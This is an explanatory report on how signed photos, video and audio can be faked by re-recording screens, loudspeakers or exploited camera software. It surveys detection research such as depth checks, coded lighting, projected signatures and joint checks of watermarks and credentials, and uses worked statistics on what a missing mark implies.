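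Participants were right 50.15% of the time (95% confidence interval 45.9 to 54.4%). They correctly identified 44.2% of the recaptures. The paper also reports a false-positive rate of 56.1%, but that fits the overall score only if it is the share of real photos that people judged correctly. If so, they also mistook about 44% of the real photos for recaptures, so they were practically unable to tell the two apart.

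The participants knew that some of the photos were recaptures, so they had more reason to be suspicious than someone scrolling through a news feed. However, the researchers chose the televisions and the scenes, and eight recaptures can't represent every screen and camera. The experiment shows that a careful forger can produce an undetectable still photo with a good television. It didn't test video, where flicker or odd movement might reveal the screen.

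### How Scoop uses depth

A television is flat, but the picture on it usually isn't of something flat. Scoop looks for that contradiction using a time-of-flight sensor, which some phones already have. The sensor sends out light and measures how long it takes to return. The distance is

d = c · t / 2,

where c is the speed of light and t is the time for the round trip. Light takes about 13 nanoseconds to reach a television 2 metres away and come back.

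Flatness alone would be a poor test, because walls, floors and tables are flat as well. Scoop therefore compares two maps of the scene:

1. The phone takes the photo and measures the depth of the scene at the same moment. It stores the depth map with the photo's provenance information.
2. When someone opens the photo in Scoop's viewer, a neural network estimates depth from the picture alone, using the kinds of clues that people use.
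3. The viewer turns both maps into sets of points in space and divides the measured one into continuous surfaces.
4. It checks whether each surface has the same shape in the estimated map. If the shapes don't agree at first, it applies a looser test and then tries to move one set of points onto the other.
5. It highlights in red any surface that still doesn't match.

For the forged interview, the sensor would measure one flat surface 2 metres away, while the network would estimate a face with a bookcase some distance behind it. For a real wall, both maps would be flat. The two maps would usually also agree if the television's edges were visible, because the networks in the researchers' trial then treated the screen as flat, so Scoop tends not to flag screens that viewers can see for themselves.

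Because Scoop checks surfaces one at a time, it can also handle partial recaptures. For example, it can highlight a cardboard figure and leave the real room around it unmarked.

### How well it worked

Liu and colleagues collected 122 scenes, 78 of which they describe as recaptures and 44 as ordinary. They displayed fakes on a projector and three televisions between 65 and 85 inches, and also used life-size cardboard cutouts. They captured every scene as a photo and as a ten-second video on both an iPhone 14 Pro and a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus.

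| Test | Recaptures detected | Ordinary scenes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, whole dataset | 94.81% | 0.02% as printed, probably 2.2% |
| iPhone with a coarser depth map | 90.91% | 17.78% |
| Samsung, whole dataset | 74.03% | 17.78% |
| iPhone, the 16 photos people judged | 100% | 12.5% |
| Samsung, the 16 photos people judged | 87.5% | 12.5% |

The paper reports 94.81% and 74.03% as accuracy, but these are the shares of recaptures that Scoop detected. The printed false-positive rate of 0.02% can't be right, because with only 45 ordinary scenes a single mistake would be 2.2%. As a fraction that is about 0.02, so the percent sign is probably an error. Even with one mistake in 45, the true rate could be as high as 12%.

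The false-alarm rate matters because recaptures are presumably rare. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 signed photos and 100 of them are misleading recaptures. At the iPhone's rates, Scoop would flag 95 of those and about 2,200 ordinary photos, so only one warning in 24 would be correct. This is a good reason to treat Scoop as the researchers do, as a tool for showing people where to look before they decide for themselves.

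The two phones failed for different reasons. When the team reduced the iPhone's depth map to roughly the Samsung's resolution, false alarms rose to the Samsung's level but detection stayed above 90%, so the Samsung's extra misses probably came from its sensor. The iPhone times the returning light directly, while the Samsung infers the time from a shift in the light's phase, which reflections can distort. The Samsung did badly on a glossy television and on scenes that mixed real objects with displays or cutouts. The researchers also had to align its depth sensor with its camera by hand.

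News clips could be harder to check. The iPhone recorded depth for video only at the coarser resolution, so its false-alarm rate for video may be closer to 18%. Analysis at that resolution took about 3 seconds per picture, so checking every frame of a 20-second clip would take about half an hour. Checking a few frames would be faster, but Liu and colleagues describe their support for video as very preliminary and warn that a forger could move the camera or the screen to create an illusion of movement.

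Storage is less of a problem. A full-resolution depth map added 648 kilobytes, or about 27%, to a photo's size. But if the map is attached to the credential, a platform that strips the credential removes the map too, so somebody has to run the check first.

### What depth can't check

The phones' depth sensors worked up to about 8 metres. The researchers think that is enough for most indoor attacks, because a screen large enough to fill the frame from further away would be very expensive. That is true for a phone's main camera, which captures a scene roughly 12 metres wide at that distance. But a 3x lens narrows the scene to 4 metres, which a projector can fill. A verifier also couldn't treat a missing depth reading as suspicious, because a genuine photo of a distant explosion wouldn't have one.

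A solid, life-size model with the right shape also defeats the comparison, because its measured and apparent depths agree. Liu and colleagues expect crude models and miniatures to fail the comparison, but they didn't test any.

Flat subjects are a more ordinary weakness. A signed contract and a television showing an altered copy of it are both flat, so Scoop's two depth maps match in either case. Scoop therefore can't detect a forged letter, bank statement or newspaper page. Forging these also takes much less skill than making a convincing deepfake, and the forger could print the document instead of showing it on a screen.

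A trustworthy time and place in the credential would expose some of these fakes. A video presented as a riot in Paris is hard to believe if the phone was in Ohio. But many pictures don't suggest a particular time or place, satellite positioning often fails indoors, and inexpensive equipment can fake its signals.

### Detectors that examine only the picture

Most existing detectors of recaptured images have no depth data, so they look for traces such as moiré, blurred edges and altered colours. In the 2018 study, Fan and colleagues trained a neural network on 29,000 originals and recaptures, including images from 234 displays and 282 printers. It classified 98.6% of small image blocks correctly. After the researchers slightly altered the recaptured blocks, it detected only 0.005% of them.

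They made those changes after the recapture and knew exactly how the detector worked. With a signing camera, any change after the recapture would break the signature, so the forger's task should be harder. Park, Vilesov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Chimera* that forgers can still succeed with ordinary cameras and displays. They reduced the accuracy of leading recapture and deepfake detectors by more than 50%, and raised the rate at which fakes passed both kinds of detector by about 15%. A newsroom shouldn't treat a pass from such software as strong evidence that a signed photo is genuine. The detectors in these experiments didn't measure depth, so the results don't show how well a depth check would resist a similar attack.

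### What camera makers offer

According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, a signature alone can't distinguish a real subject from a picture on a high-definition monitor. Supported Sony cameras therefore add depth information when they take a picture, and a validation service that Sony sells to news organisations uses this to judge whether the subject was three-dimensional.

Digital Camera World reports that the depth information is tied to the autofocus system and that Sony has extended the check from photos to video. The same sensor captures picture and depth through the same lens, so a forger can't show one scene to the camera and another to a separate depth sensor.

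The drawback is probably limited range. Most autofocus systems of this kind compare light from opposite sides of the lens. With a 50-millimetre lens and viewpoints 25 millimetres apart, objects at 10 and 12 metres shift relative to each other by about 0.02 millimetres on the sensor. At 100 and 120 metres the shift is about 0.002 millimetres, less than the width of a typical pixel. A real skyline would look nearly as flat as a screen, although the focusing distance could still reveal a television close to the camera.

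Nobody seems to have published an independent test of Sony's check, and Sony promises high accuracy without giving an error rate. Sony says some of its cameras, including the PXW-Z300 news camcorder, don't support the check. Only subscribers to the service can run it, so viewers don't normally see the result. A newsroom can publish a link to Sony's report on a picture, but that feature was still in beta testing in mid-2026.

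Google's Pixel 10 phones sign every photo taken with their standard camera app. Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced that the app had reached Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating in C2PA's conformance programme. The rating applies to the app rather than to its photos. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* defines the level as the degree of confidence that the claims a product signs reflect its intended behaviour. A camera app is meant to record the light that reaches the sensor and sign the result, so it is working as intended when it signs a photo of a television screen.

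A high assurance level is still useful because it means someone is less likely to have tampered with the app or stolen its key. But I think camera labels should also show whether the device checked for depth. "Captured with a camera; no depth check" would be awkward, but it would give viewers information that the assurance level doesn't.

### Signed fakes in 2025 and 2026

The best-known signed fake of 2025 came from a fault in a camera's software. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the photographer Adam Horshack obtained a valid credential for a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!". He photographed the graphic with a camera that didn't sign its images, then used the multiple-exposure mode on a second camera, which signed the picture as if it had taken it.

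Horshack then obtained a credential for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) stresses that this was an exact digital copy of the AI image, with no screen involved. In both cases, the signing camera's software accepted and signed an existing file without recording light from the fake, so neither picture was a recapture attack.

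Nikon suspended its authenticity service without giving a reason, RedShark News reported. The suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates. Nikon later said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. heise online's *Photo news* noted that some checking sites still accepted the false images, and Golaszewski and colleagues found the same problem in one validator months later.

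Other attacks target the hardware and have different remedies from recapture. *Signing Right Away* describes feeding a fabricated video into the connection between a camera's sensor and its processor, which in most devices neither encrypts nor authenticates the data. The paper also notes that the security firm ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from Canon and Nikon cameras and announced its findings in 2010 and 2011.

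| Problem | What gets a signature | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Recapture | A true recording of a fake | Evidence about the scene, such as depth |
| Fault in signing software | A file from somewhere else | Corrected software and revoked certificates |
| False data sent to the processor | A picture the sensor never recorded | An authenticated link from the sensor |
| Stolen key | Any file the thief chooses | Better key storage and revoked certificates |

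A manufacturer can fix a software fault with an update, but it can't use one to stop a camera from photographing a television. Revoking the camera's certificate would also do little good, because the camera is working properly and the forger can use another camera.

The recapture attacks described in detail so far come from research. Nobody seems to have reported one being used in misinformation that circulated in 2025 or 2026. The lack of reports is weak evidence that none was, because a successful recapture looks like any other signed photo. Forgers may also have had little reason to try, since most platforms don't show credentials and most viewers don't expect them.

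### A recorder in front of a loudspeaker

The same attack works on sound. Someone can generate a politician's voice, play it through a loudspeaker and record it with a device that signs its recordings. The credential is correct, because the device did record that sound, and playing the voice through a loudspeaker may destroy any watermark that the voice generator added.

Young and colleagues treat sound recorders much like cameras. They say an ordinary offline device can't provide high-confidence provenance, and they recommend secure enclaves, isolated areas of hardware that protect keys and software. An enclave would make a recorder harder to tamper with, but the microphone would still pick up a fake played through a loudspeaker.

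Sound also has no obvious equivalent of the flat television screen in Scoop. A synthetic voice often has no echo, and playing it in a real room adds that room's echo, as if a person were speaking there. Several microphones could estimate where the sound came from, but the forger could put the loudspeaker where the politician was supposed to be sitting.

Playing a fake through a loudspeaker and re-recording it could leave some traces. A small loudspeaker produces little bass, and if the fake already contained an echo, the recording would contain the echoes of two rooms. These traces are weak grounds for an accusation, though, because much genuine news audio also comes out of loudspeakers. A reporter at a press conference often records the public address system, and a recording of a phone call on speaker has passed through two devices and perhaps two rooms. Software that looks for synthetic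 speech isn't a dependable alternative. Young and colleagues describe fake audio as difficult to detect because languages, voices, recording quality and compression vary so much.

No one seems to have published an experiment on signed sound like Scoop's experiment on pictures. Until someone does, a signed voice recording deserves less trust than a signed photo that has passed a depth check.

### Is the physical effort a protection?

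Software lets someone at a desk produce thousands of fakes, whereas a recapture needs a room, a screen and a camera. Liu and colleagues accept that this makes forgery harder, but not much harder in their view, because a television and a way to mount a phone in front of it are enough.

Most of that effort goes into the first fake. Once the phone is in position, the forger only has to change the picture on the screen. At one photo every ten seconds, a single phone could sign 360 fakes an hour. Partial recaptures take more work, because someone has to match the lighting and arrange real people or objects in front of the screen.

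The number of fakes could expose such a forger if they could all be traced to one device, but Lynch and Hanna say that nobody can use a Pixel's certificates to link its images to one another or to the person who took them. That protects a witness who photographs police violence, and I wouldn't give it up to catch forgers, but it also means a platform couldn't use the certificates to notice that 360 fakes came from the same phone.

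The effort argument is more convincing for professional cameras. Sony sells its signing licences to news organisations and related photojournalists, so a newsroom usually knows who sent a picture and can ask for other frames from the same event, and a staff photographer who faked a picture would risk their career.

Z System User's *Content Inauthentication* concedes that most people would never attempt anything as convoluted as exploiting the Nikon fault, but argues that authentication has to be completely secure even in such unusual cases. No camera can meet that standard if people can put whatever they like in front of it. The effort may deter a forger who wants to flood a platform with worthless pictures, but an hour spent filming a television is little work for one convincing clip of a candidate on the night before an election.

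## Can a mark be placed in the scene itself?

The organisers of an event can put a mark in its lighting, so that every phone in the audience records the mark without having to sign the video. One such system detected every one of more than 2,000 deepfakes made from marked speeches, but the camera had to stay still and keep the marked surface in view. Nobody seems to have published an equally good way to mark the sound of a speech.

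Marking the scene could expose a recapture attack that a signing camera would miss. Suppose the studio's lamps flicker in a secret pattern during the interview. If a forger replaces the guest's face and recaptures the result with a signing phone, the new face won't flicker in that pattern.

### How coded lamps work

Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Coded Illumination*, describe a method that a team based mainly at Cornell developed:

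1. A small computer makes a lamp slightly brighter and dimmer in a random pattern, the code, which the organisers keep secret. The code uses frequencies from 2 to 9 hertz. Slower changes might trigger a camera's automatic exposure, and a camera that records 24 frames a second can't capture anything above 12 hertz.
2. Someone films the event with an ordinary camera. Every surface in the lamp's light brightens and dims with the lamp.
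3. The verifier averages the brightness of each frame and slides the code along the result until the two match. The match shows when the camera recorded each part of the video.
4. For each pixel, the verifier measures how strongly the brightness follows the code. Together these measurements form a code image, a rough picture of the scene as it would look if the coded lamp were the only light.
5. An analyst compares the code image with the video.

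The brightness of a pixel in frame t is

y(t) = (L + c(t)) · r + n(t),

where L is the steady light, c is the code, n is camera noise and r is the share of the light that the surface sends to the camera. The verifier estimates r as

Σ c(t) · y(t) / Σ c(t)², summed over the frames.

The steady light nearly cancels out because the code is positive about as often as it is negative. If the code changes a pixel by 1 level out of 255 and noise changes it by 2, noise hides the code in any single frame. Most of the Cornell experiments combined 450 frames (15 seconds at 30 frames a second), which would make the code about ten times as strong as the remaining noise.

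### What coded lamps can reveal

One of the Cornell tests closely resembles the forged interview. Three cameras filmed a guest who said that fake video in political campaigns was worrying. The team then replaced the answers with footage from an earlier sound check, so that the guest seemed to support using fakes. The code showed that the camera had recorded the answers before the questions.

In a conference room, the team gave a lamp and a large monitor separate codes, then digitally added a stuffed animal to the table. The animal appeared black in both code images because it had never reflected coded light, and it cast no shadow in them. Captions and a station's logo would presumably look black too, so an analyst would have to decide which changes matter.

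Michael and colleagues demonstrated the method in nine real scenes but give no overall detection rate. At one public event, an audience of more than 100 people didn't notice the flicker. The team edited videos of four scenes and put them through YouTube's and Reddit's compression. The code still revealed a slowdown to 0.6 times the original speed, a short acceleration and two disguised cuts. Under extreme compression, the code images deteriorate before the timing estimate does, because that estimate combines evidence from the whole frame.

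Sunlight makes the code harder to match because brighter light produces more camera noise. In the outdoor test, matching the code to the whole frame failed, but matching it in shaded areas still worked. Constant movement, overexposed areas and surfaces that the lamp doesn't reach also make the results less certain.

An edit is especially hard to detect if it multiplies a pixel's brightness by the same number in every frame, because the pixel's flicker then changes in proportion, just as if the surface had been a different colour. A forger could recolour a jacket this way, and perhaps alter the lettering on a sign. The method also can't reveal a false soundtrack over an unedited picture, since the code is only in the light.

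### Projecting a signed description of the speaker

VeriLight, a system from Columbia University and MIT, projects information about the speech itself. Schwartz, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures*, place a unit with a camera and a small projector near the speaker. Every 4.5 seconds the unit does the following:

1. Software measures the speaker's facial features and the movements of the face and lips. It doesn't record the words.
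2. It reduces the identity and the movements to 150 bits each. Similar measurements produce similar bits, so a phone filming from another angle can still get a close match.
3. It adds a window number and an 80-bit tag that only someone with the secret key can compute.
4. During the next 4.5 seconds, the projector shines this information onto a nearby wall, curtain or podium as a grid of faintly flickering cells.

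To check a video, software finds the grid, reads the data and verifies the tag. It then measures the face in the video and compares those measurements with the projected description. If the forger changed the guest's lip movements, the two should not match.

The 150-bit codes tolerate small differences because each bit records which side of a randomly chosen plane a list of measurements falls on. Two lists at an angle of 18 degrees to each other should differ in about 15 of their 150 bits.

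Schwartz and colleagues used four cameras to film 20 people reading aloud, collecting 257 minutes of video. They made deepfakes with five programs and left the projected grid intact. VeriLight detected all the fakes. It rated a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real video at least 99% of the time (an AUC of at least 0.99). Most of its errors were real videos that it labelled fake, but the team measured recall and AUC rather than the false-alarm rate. VeriLight also couldn't find the grid in six of the 474 original videos, and all six came from one participant's session.

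Short edits are harder to catch. The AUC was 0.90 or higher when a fake replaced at least 30% of a 4.5-second window (1.35 seconds), but it fell to 0.72 when the fake replaced only 10 to 20%. Changing "do" to "do not" could therefore escape detection.

In separate tests, the team projected random data for 100 seconds under each condition and measured how many bits were wrong.

| Condition | Wrong before error correction | Wrong after error correction |
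|---|---|---|
| 2 m away, up to 60° to the side | 1–2% | 0% |
| 3.5 m away, up to 60° | 4–5% | 0% |
| 5 m away, up to 60° | 12–13% | 1–3% |
| Converted to H.264 or MPEG-4 | 2–4% | 0% |
| Bit rate reduced by 90% | 2% | 0% |
| Contrast or exposure changed by 50% | 1–4% | 0% |

The projected data also survived in ten combinations of surface and lighting, three of them outdoors. The limit was ambient light of about 4,000 lux, roughly 20 times the brightness of a typical room. The compression test was less demanding than a 90% reduction suggests, because the original video used 19 megabits a second. The compressed video still used 1.9 megabits a second, and some viewers receive streams below 1.5.

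VeriLight needs the camera to stay still and keep the whole grid in view. Many people in an audience film with handheld phones, which move, and a newsroom that crops the speech into a vertical clip could cut the grid off. Coded lamps are more flexible because they light the speaker directly and the Cornell software can steady handheld footage before analysing it. The VeriLight team expects similar software to correct for camera movement but hasn't yet added it.

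### Can a forger copy the mark?

Schwartz and colleagues argue that forgers could copy the Cornell code from a real video onto a fake, because the code doesn't depend on what happens in the scene. That is a real weakness, but a convincing copy needs flicker that matches the shape, colour and shadows of the fake objects as well as the right timing. Michael and colleagues found that the attacks they tried tended to leave traces of the original scene or inconsistent lighting, though they don't rule out better attacks.

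Copying VeriLight's grid onto a different speech fails because the projected description no longer matches the face. The team also tried to train deepfake software to produce a false video whose description matched the original's. One model passed the check only by reproducing the real facial movements, which defeated the purpose, and another never passed.

VeriLight is vulnerable to its own version of the recapture attack, though. A forger with access to the unit could place it in front of a television showing a fake, record the light it projects and add that light to the fake. The light would carry an accurate description of the fake, so the two would match. Schwartz and colleagues suggest adding a depth sensor so that the unit can recognise a flat screen, but they haven't tested one.

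### A badge that needs no lamp

A speaker can also wear a mark. In *Moiré Video Authentication*, Qing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made a badge from a ridged plastic sheet over printed stripes. The two patterns have slightly different spacings, 0.508 and 0.52 millimetres, so together they produce broad bands called fringes. When the camera or speaker moves sideways, the two layers appear to shift relative to each other, and the fringes move about 42 times as far as that shift. In a real video, once software has corrected for the camera turning, the fringes should move in step with the badge's position in the frame.

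The average correlation between the two movements was 0.87 in 87 real videos, filmed from about 1 to 3 metres away, and 0.57 in 92 AI-generated ones. The scores overlap considerably. If they are normally distributed with the reported spreads, a threshold of 0.72 would reject about 14% of real videos and accept 24% of the fakes. The test favoured the forger, for instance by starting each fake from a real frame and keeping only the most convincing results.

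The badge needs no power or secret key, but a forger can replace the face in a video without altering the badge. Qing and colleagues suggest asking people on video calls to wave the badge in front of their faces, so that face-swapping software would have to alter both. They also acknowledge that future video generators could simulate the badge's optics correctly.

### Can organisers mark live speech?

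*Is this my president speaking?* (Shahid and Roy, 2023) describes TalkLock, a system that uses a phone or tablet placed beside the speaker. The device extracts features of the speech that should survive echo and noise, and displays them with a digital signature in a changing series of QR codes. Anyone who films the speaker also films the codes. Software can then verify the signature with the speaker's public key and compare the features with the video's soundtrack.

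Shahid and Roy report that TalkLock is 94.4% accurate across different voices, languages, rooms and distances. Schwartz and colleagues say its accuracy falls below 90% beyond about 60 centimetres or in noisy surroundings, which would exclude most of an audience. They were presenting a rival system, but echo and noise do affect TalkLock's comparison, because the tablet and the phone pick up the speech from different places. The codes are also conspicuous, since they must be more than 20 centimetres across for phones to read them from 3 metres away at an angle. A sound-only recording doesn't contain them.

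A mark in the sound itself would avoid that last problem. In *Sonic Watermarking*, Tachibana (2004) tested one that could help concert organisers trace illegal recordings. A microphone picks up the music, a computer calculates how much extra sound the music will hide, and a loudspeaker plays a watermark into the hall. The detector read a 64-bit message from 30 seconds of music and worked reliably on popular and orchestral pieces, even after MP3 compression.

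The delay makes this difficult for speech. Sound takes about 15 milliseconds to travel 5 metres to the microphone, and the computer then needs time to respond. After a loud sound stops, it fully hides a later one for only about 5 milliseconds, so the watermark could become audible in the pauses between words. The watermark also carries too little data to check what someone said. At 64 bits every 30 seconds, sending VeriLight's 80-bit tag alone would take 37.5 seconds, nearly twice the length of a 20-second news clip. The watermark could identify the event, but a forger could change the words and leave enough of the watermark intact for it to be read.

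*SpeechVerifier* (2025) stores a fingerprint of the speech in a watermark, so that listeners can check whether the speech still matches the fingerprint. But it adds the watermark to the audio file, so it protects the publisher's own recording, not recordings made by the audience.

An earlier proposal, *Improvements to time bracketed authentication*, would let sound control some of the room's lights. In a police interview, the lights would respond visibly to everyone's speech, so a soundtrack altered later would no longer match them. This could provide a check on the sound, which coded lamps and VeriLight do not.

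### Watermarking inside the camera

A camera can mark its own pictures at events where nobody has prepared the lighting. Kherraz (2025), in *On-Device Watermarking*, proposes a chip that signs the data as soon as the sensor's signal is digitized. Despite the title, this is a cryptographic signature, not a hidden watermark, so it does not survive compression or recapture. The camera's own processing also changes the data after the chip signs it.

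For provenance to survive recapture, the camera would also have to hide a watermark in the pixels of the finished image. StegaStamp shows that this can work, but its pattern is probably too visible for a professional photographer to accept in every picture.

Such a camera would also watermark a fake shown on a television, so its watermark wouldn't show whether the scene was real. But if a phone's picture also contained an older watermark from a studio camera or an AI generator, the phone had probably photographed a screen or print. This check would fail if the phone's watermark damaged the older one, or if a forger started with a fake that had no watermark.

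Privacy is another difficulty. Kherraz warns that a unique key in each device could let a hostile government link a journalist's pictures, and suggests that each chip choose randomly from a set of keys. A hidden watermark should likewise use a new identifier for every picture, because a newsroom can't remove a watermark as easily as metadata.

### Would a second recording keep the mark?

If someone films a marked speech from a television with a phone, the timing information from coded lamps has the best chance of surviving, because the phone only needs to record slow changes in the picture's average brightness. Automatic exposure, or a television that adjusts its own backlight, could still interfere. The code images would probably degrade more, since they depend on faint changes in individual pixels.

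VeriLight's cells had to be at least 35 pixels wide for error-free reading. If the television fills half the width of the phone's frame, each cell shrinks by half, so it would have to be 70 pixels wide in the original 1080p video. With 16 cells in a row, the grid would take up 1,120 pixels of the picture's 1,920-pixel width. A broadcaster is unlikely to give a flickering wall that much of the frame. TalkLock's high-contrast QR codes might do better, but its comparison would have to work despite the echo of a second room. None of these systems seems to have a published test of a second recording.

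### Who prepares the event and holds the key?

Marked lighting suits press conferences, debates and studio interviews, but it does not help a witness who films an explosion or police violence. A missing mark is suspicious only if the verifier knows that the lamps were on.

VeriLight also depends on a secret key. The same key creates and checks its tags, so anyone who could check a video independently could also forge a tag. Its developers therefore propose a secure online service that checks videos for the public. They chose this kind of tag because a common public-key signature would be more than ten times as large and wouldn't fit in the projected light.

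The speaker is a poor choice to control the equipment, because a politician who expected an awkward question could switch it off, then use the missing mark to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Schwartz and colleagues do not try to prevent such false denials. For a debate, the broadcaster or an independent host would be a better operator, because the candidates would then have less control over which recordings the public could verify.

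## How far can provenance be relied on against AI misinformation?

A valid credential on an unchanged file is good evidence of who signed it, but a missing credential or watermark is poor evidence of whether a clip is real. This would be true even if every watermark survived re-recording, because many AI tools don't add watermarks and most cameras don't sign their files. For a clip filmed off a television, provenance is most useful for finding the original.

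### What a lost mark costs

AI companies mark their output so that people can recognise it as synthetic. If the mark disappears, a viewer may mistake a fake for a real recording, which harms both the viewer and anyone the fake depicts.

Broadcasters and photographers sign genuine recordings so people can trust the footage. If the signature disappears, a real clip looks like any other unsigned clip. This matters more as viewers come to expect signatures.

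A mark can also help someone trace a copy to its source. If the mark is lost, they have to try a fingerprint, search an archive or ask the broadcaster. This takes time, but a failed search doesn't by itself mislead anyone. An uncertain match can still be useful for tracing, because a person can check it by playing the copy and the original side by side.

Susser and colleagues point out that a traditional watermark should be hard to forge, whereas an AI watermark should be hard to remove. In practice, an AI watermark also needs to be hard to forge, because someone who can add one to a genuine recording can make that recording look fake.

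### What a missing watermark tells a viewer

Suppose 1,000 clips about an election are circulating, and AI tools made 300 of them. The tools marked 60% of those, or 180, and half of the marks survived compression, cropping and re-recording. A detector finds the remaining 90 marks. Of the 910 clips without a readable mark, 700 are genuine and 210 are AI-made, so a clip without a readable mark has a 23% chance of being AI-made, compared with 30% before anyone ran the detector.

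If every mark had survived, the figure would be 15%, because the tools never marked the other 120 AI clips. In general, if a is the share of clips that are AI-made, c the share of those that the tools marked, and s the share of marks that survive, the chance that an unmarked clip is AI-made is

a(1 − cs) / (1 − acs).

Doubling coverage helps as much as doubling survival because the two appear only as the product cs. The table uses an AI share of 30% and a false-alarm rate of zero.

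| AI clips marked | Marks that survive | Chance that an unmarked clip is AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 50% | 26% |
| 60% | 50% | 23% |
| 100% | 50% | 18% |
| 60% | 100% | 15% |
| 90% | 90% | 8% |

A survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. The share of AI-generated images with adequate watermarking could be higher or lower, depending on which generators people use.

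Deceptive clips are probably less likely than other AI clips to keep a mark, because someone who wants to deceive can choose a tool that adds none. Suppose 30 of the 300 AI clips are deliberate deceptions, and only 3 of those are among the 90 clips whose marks survive. The other 27 make up about 3% of the 910 unmarked clips, the same share that deceptions made up of the original 1,000. The detector has found 30% of the AI clips, but an unmarked clip is still about as likely to be deceptive as any clip was before detection.

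A detected mark is stronger evidence than a missing one, provided that false alarms are rare. Suppose 300 of 1,000 clips are AI-made and the detector finds the mark in 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 700 genuine clips, 7 of its 97 warnings are wrong, or about 7%. But if only 10 of the 1,000 clips were AI-made, it would find 3 of them and wrongly flag about 10 genuine ones, so roughly three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong.

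The same reasoning applies to signatures on genuine clips, and it means that losing a signature does much more damage when most recordings are signed. If 5% of the 700 genuine clips reach viewers with a valid credential and none of the fakes do, an unsigned clip has a 31% chance of being AI-made, barely more than before. If 90% of them do, only 70 genuine clips are unsigned, and an unsigned clip has an 81% chance of being AI-made. Viewers would then have good statistical reason to distrust those 70, which might include a witness's video of police violence or a genuine broadcast that someone filmed with a phone.

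### Microsoft's standard for high confidence

Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations, drawn from three possible results for an attached credential, five for a watermark and five for a fingerprint. They assume that a company creates and signs the content in a secure online system and keeps a database for each technique. The table groups the combinations by the confidence they assign to each.

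| Confidence | Combinations | What the checks find |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | The hash matches an attached credential (16) or one found through a watermark (4) |
| Low | 10 | A watermark leads to a credential, but the hash doesn't match |
| Lowest | 18 | A fingerprint matches, but no watermark leads to a credential |
| None | 12 | Neither a watermark nor a fingerprint gives a usable result |

Filming the screen changes all the data, so the phone recording of the television interview gets a low rating at best, even if its watermark leads to the right programme.

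The 20 high-confidence combinations are a third of the possibilities, but that doesn't mean a third of the clips people see will fall into them. Young and colleagues expect most files to give no result until credentials become more common. The four combinations that depend on a watermark cover only files whose credential has been lost or replaced while the picture and sound data stayed exactly the same, which rarely happens when a platform re-encodes uploads.

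The study recommends keeping weaker results from the public, or at least separating them clearly from high-confidence ones. It also recommends showing which part of a picture was edited, with a thumbnail of the earlier version where possible, and letting users download the full credential. If credentials become common and people grow suspicious of content without them, checking tools might also need to display a message that the provenance is unknown.

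That last suggestion already seems useful for re-recorded clips. A viewer who gets no answer may assume that the check found nothing wrong, but one who sees "This recording can't be verified" at least knows that the question is open.

### Attacks that make real media look fake

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attack" for one that makes genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine. Their example of the first kind doesn't require breaking any security:

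1. An attacker opens a genuine photograph in an AI editing tool.
2. The attacker uses the tool to change a small, unimportant detail.
3. The tool adds its watermark and signs a credential that correctly records the use of AI.
4. A simple checker reads the watermark and labels the whole picture as AI-generated.

A politician's supporters could do this to an embarrassing interview by changing one book on the shelf behind the guest. They could then circulate the edited version, point to the label and claim that the interview never happened. A checker that displayed the original frame and highlighted the book would expose the trick.

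Re-recording could remove that defence. If someone filmed the edited interview with a phone, the recording would lose the credential that records what changed, but it might keep the AI tool's watermark. A detector would then report AI involvement but couldn't show that it was limited to one book. A more durable watermark would make this more likely.

In the opposite attack, a forger removes the marks from an AI picture and gets a camera credential for it, as with the signed fakes described earlier. Young and colleagues also describe an attack on unsigned metadata, in which someone changes the date on a genuine photograph to present an old disaster as new. A checker that reads only signed metadata would ignore the false date. But someone can film an old broadcast about a disaster and get a valid credential with today's date, which would be correct for the recording but misleading about the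 disaster.

### When a credential and a watermark disagree

A file can contain both a valid credential that describes human editing and a watermark that identifies the picture as AI-made. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced 500 such files in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. They generated 500 images, added a 256-bit PixelSeal watermark to each, and signed them with one of two credentials. The accurate credential listed an AI model as the image's creator. The misleading one listed only a person's edit in a photo editor and omitted the field that describes how the image originated.

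Both credentials were cryptographically valid, because the signature covers whatever the signer writes. The researchers uploaded one of the images to the Content Authenticity Initiative's public checking site. The site identified the image as AI-generated when it carried the honest credential, but described it as human-edited, with no mention of AI, when it carried the misleading one. Both times the site warned that it didn't recognise the signer, because the researchers had issued their own certificate. A certificate from a trusted company would have removed that warning.

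The team proposes checking the credential and the watermark together. If the credential is valid and doesn't mention AI, but at least 75% of the watermark's bits match, the software reports a contradiction. In the team's test, the software correctly classified all 3,500 files, including 1,500 contradictory ones that the team had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing.

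The perfect score mainly shows that PixelSeal survived those changes, since even the worst image had 90% of its bits right. The test used one watermark, only still images and no cameras. Nemecek and colleagues acknowledge that with a weaker watermark, the misleading credential might be the only evidence left, in which case a joint check would find nothing wrong.

A contradiction also doesn't show which signal is misleading. Someone may have used the credential to hide the use of AI, or copied an AI watermark onto a genuine photograph. Or a photographer may have innocently removed a lamp post with an AI tool and then signed the picture in software that didn't record the edit. A contradiction is therefore a reason to investigate the picture, not to label it as fake.

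Joint checking could also expose a recapture attack if the fake's AI watermark survived filming, but nobody seems to have tested this with real cameras.

### What the law requires

In its code of practice, the European Union asks AI companies to make their marks survive re-recording, but neither the code nor the law behind it sets a test that a mark must pass.

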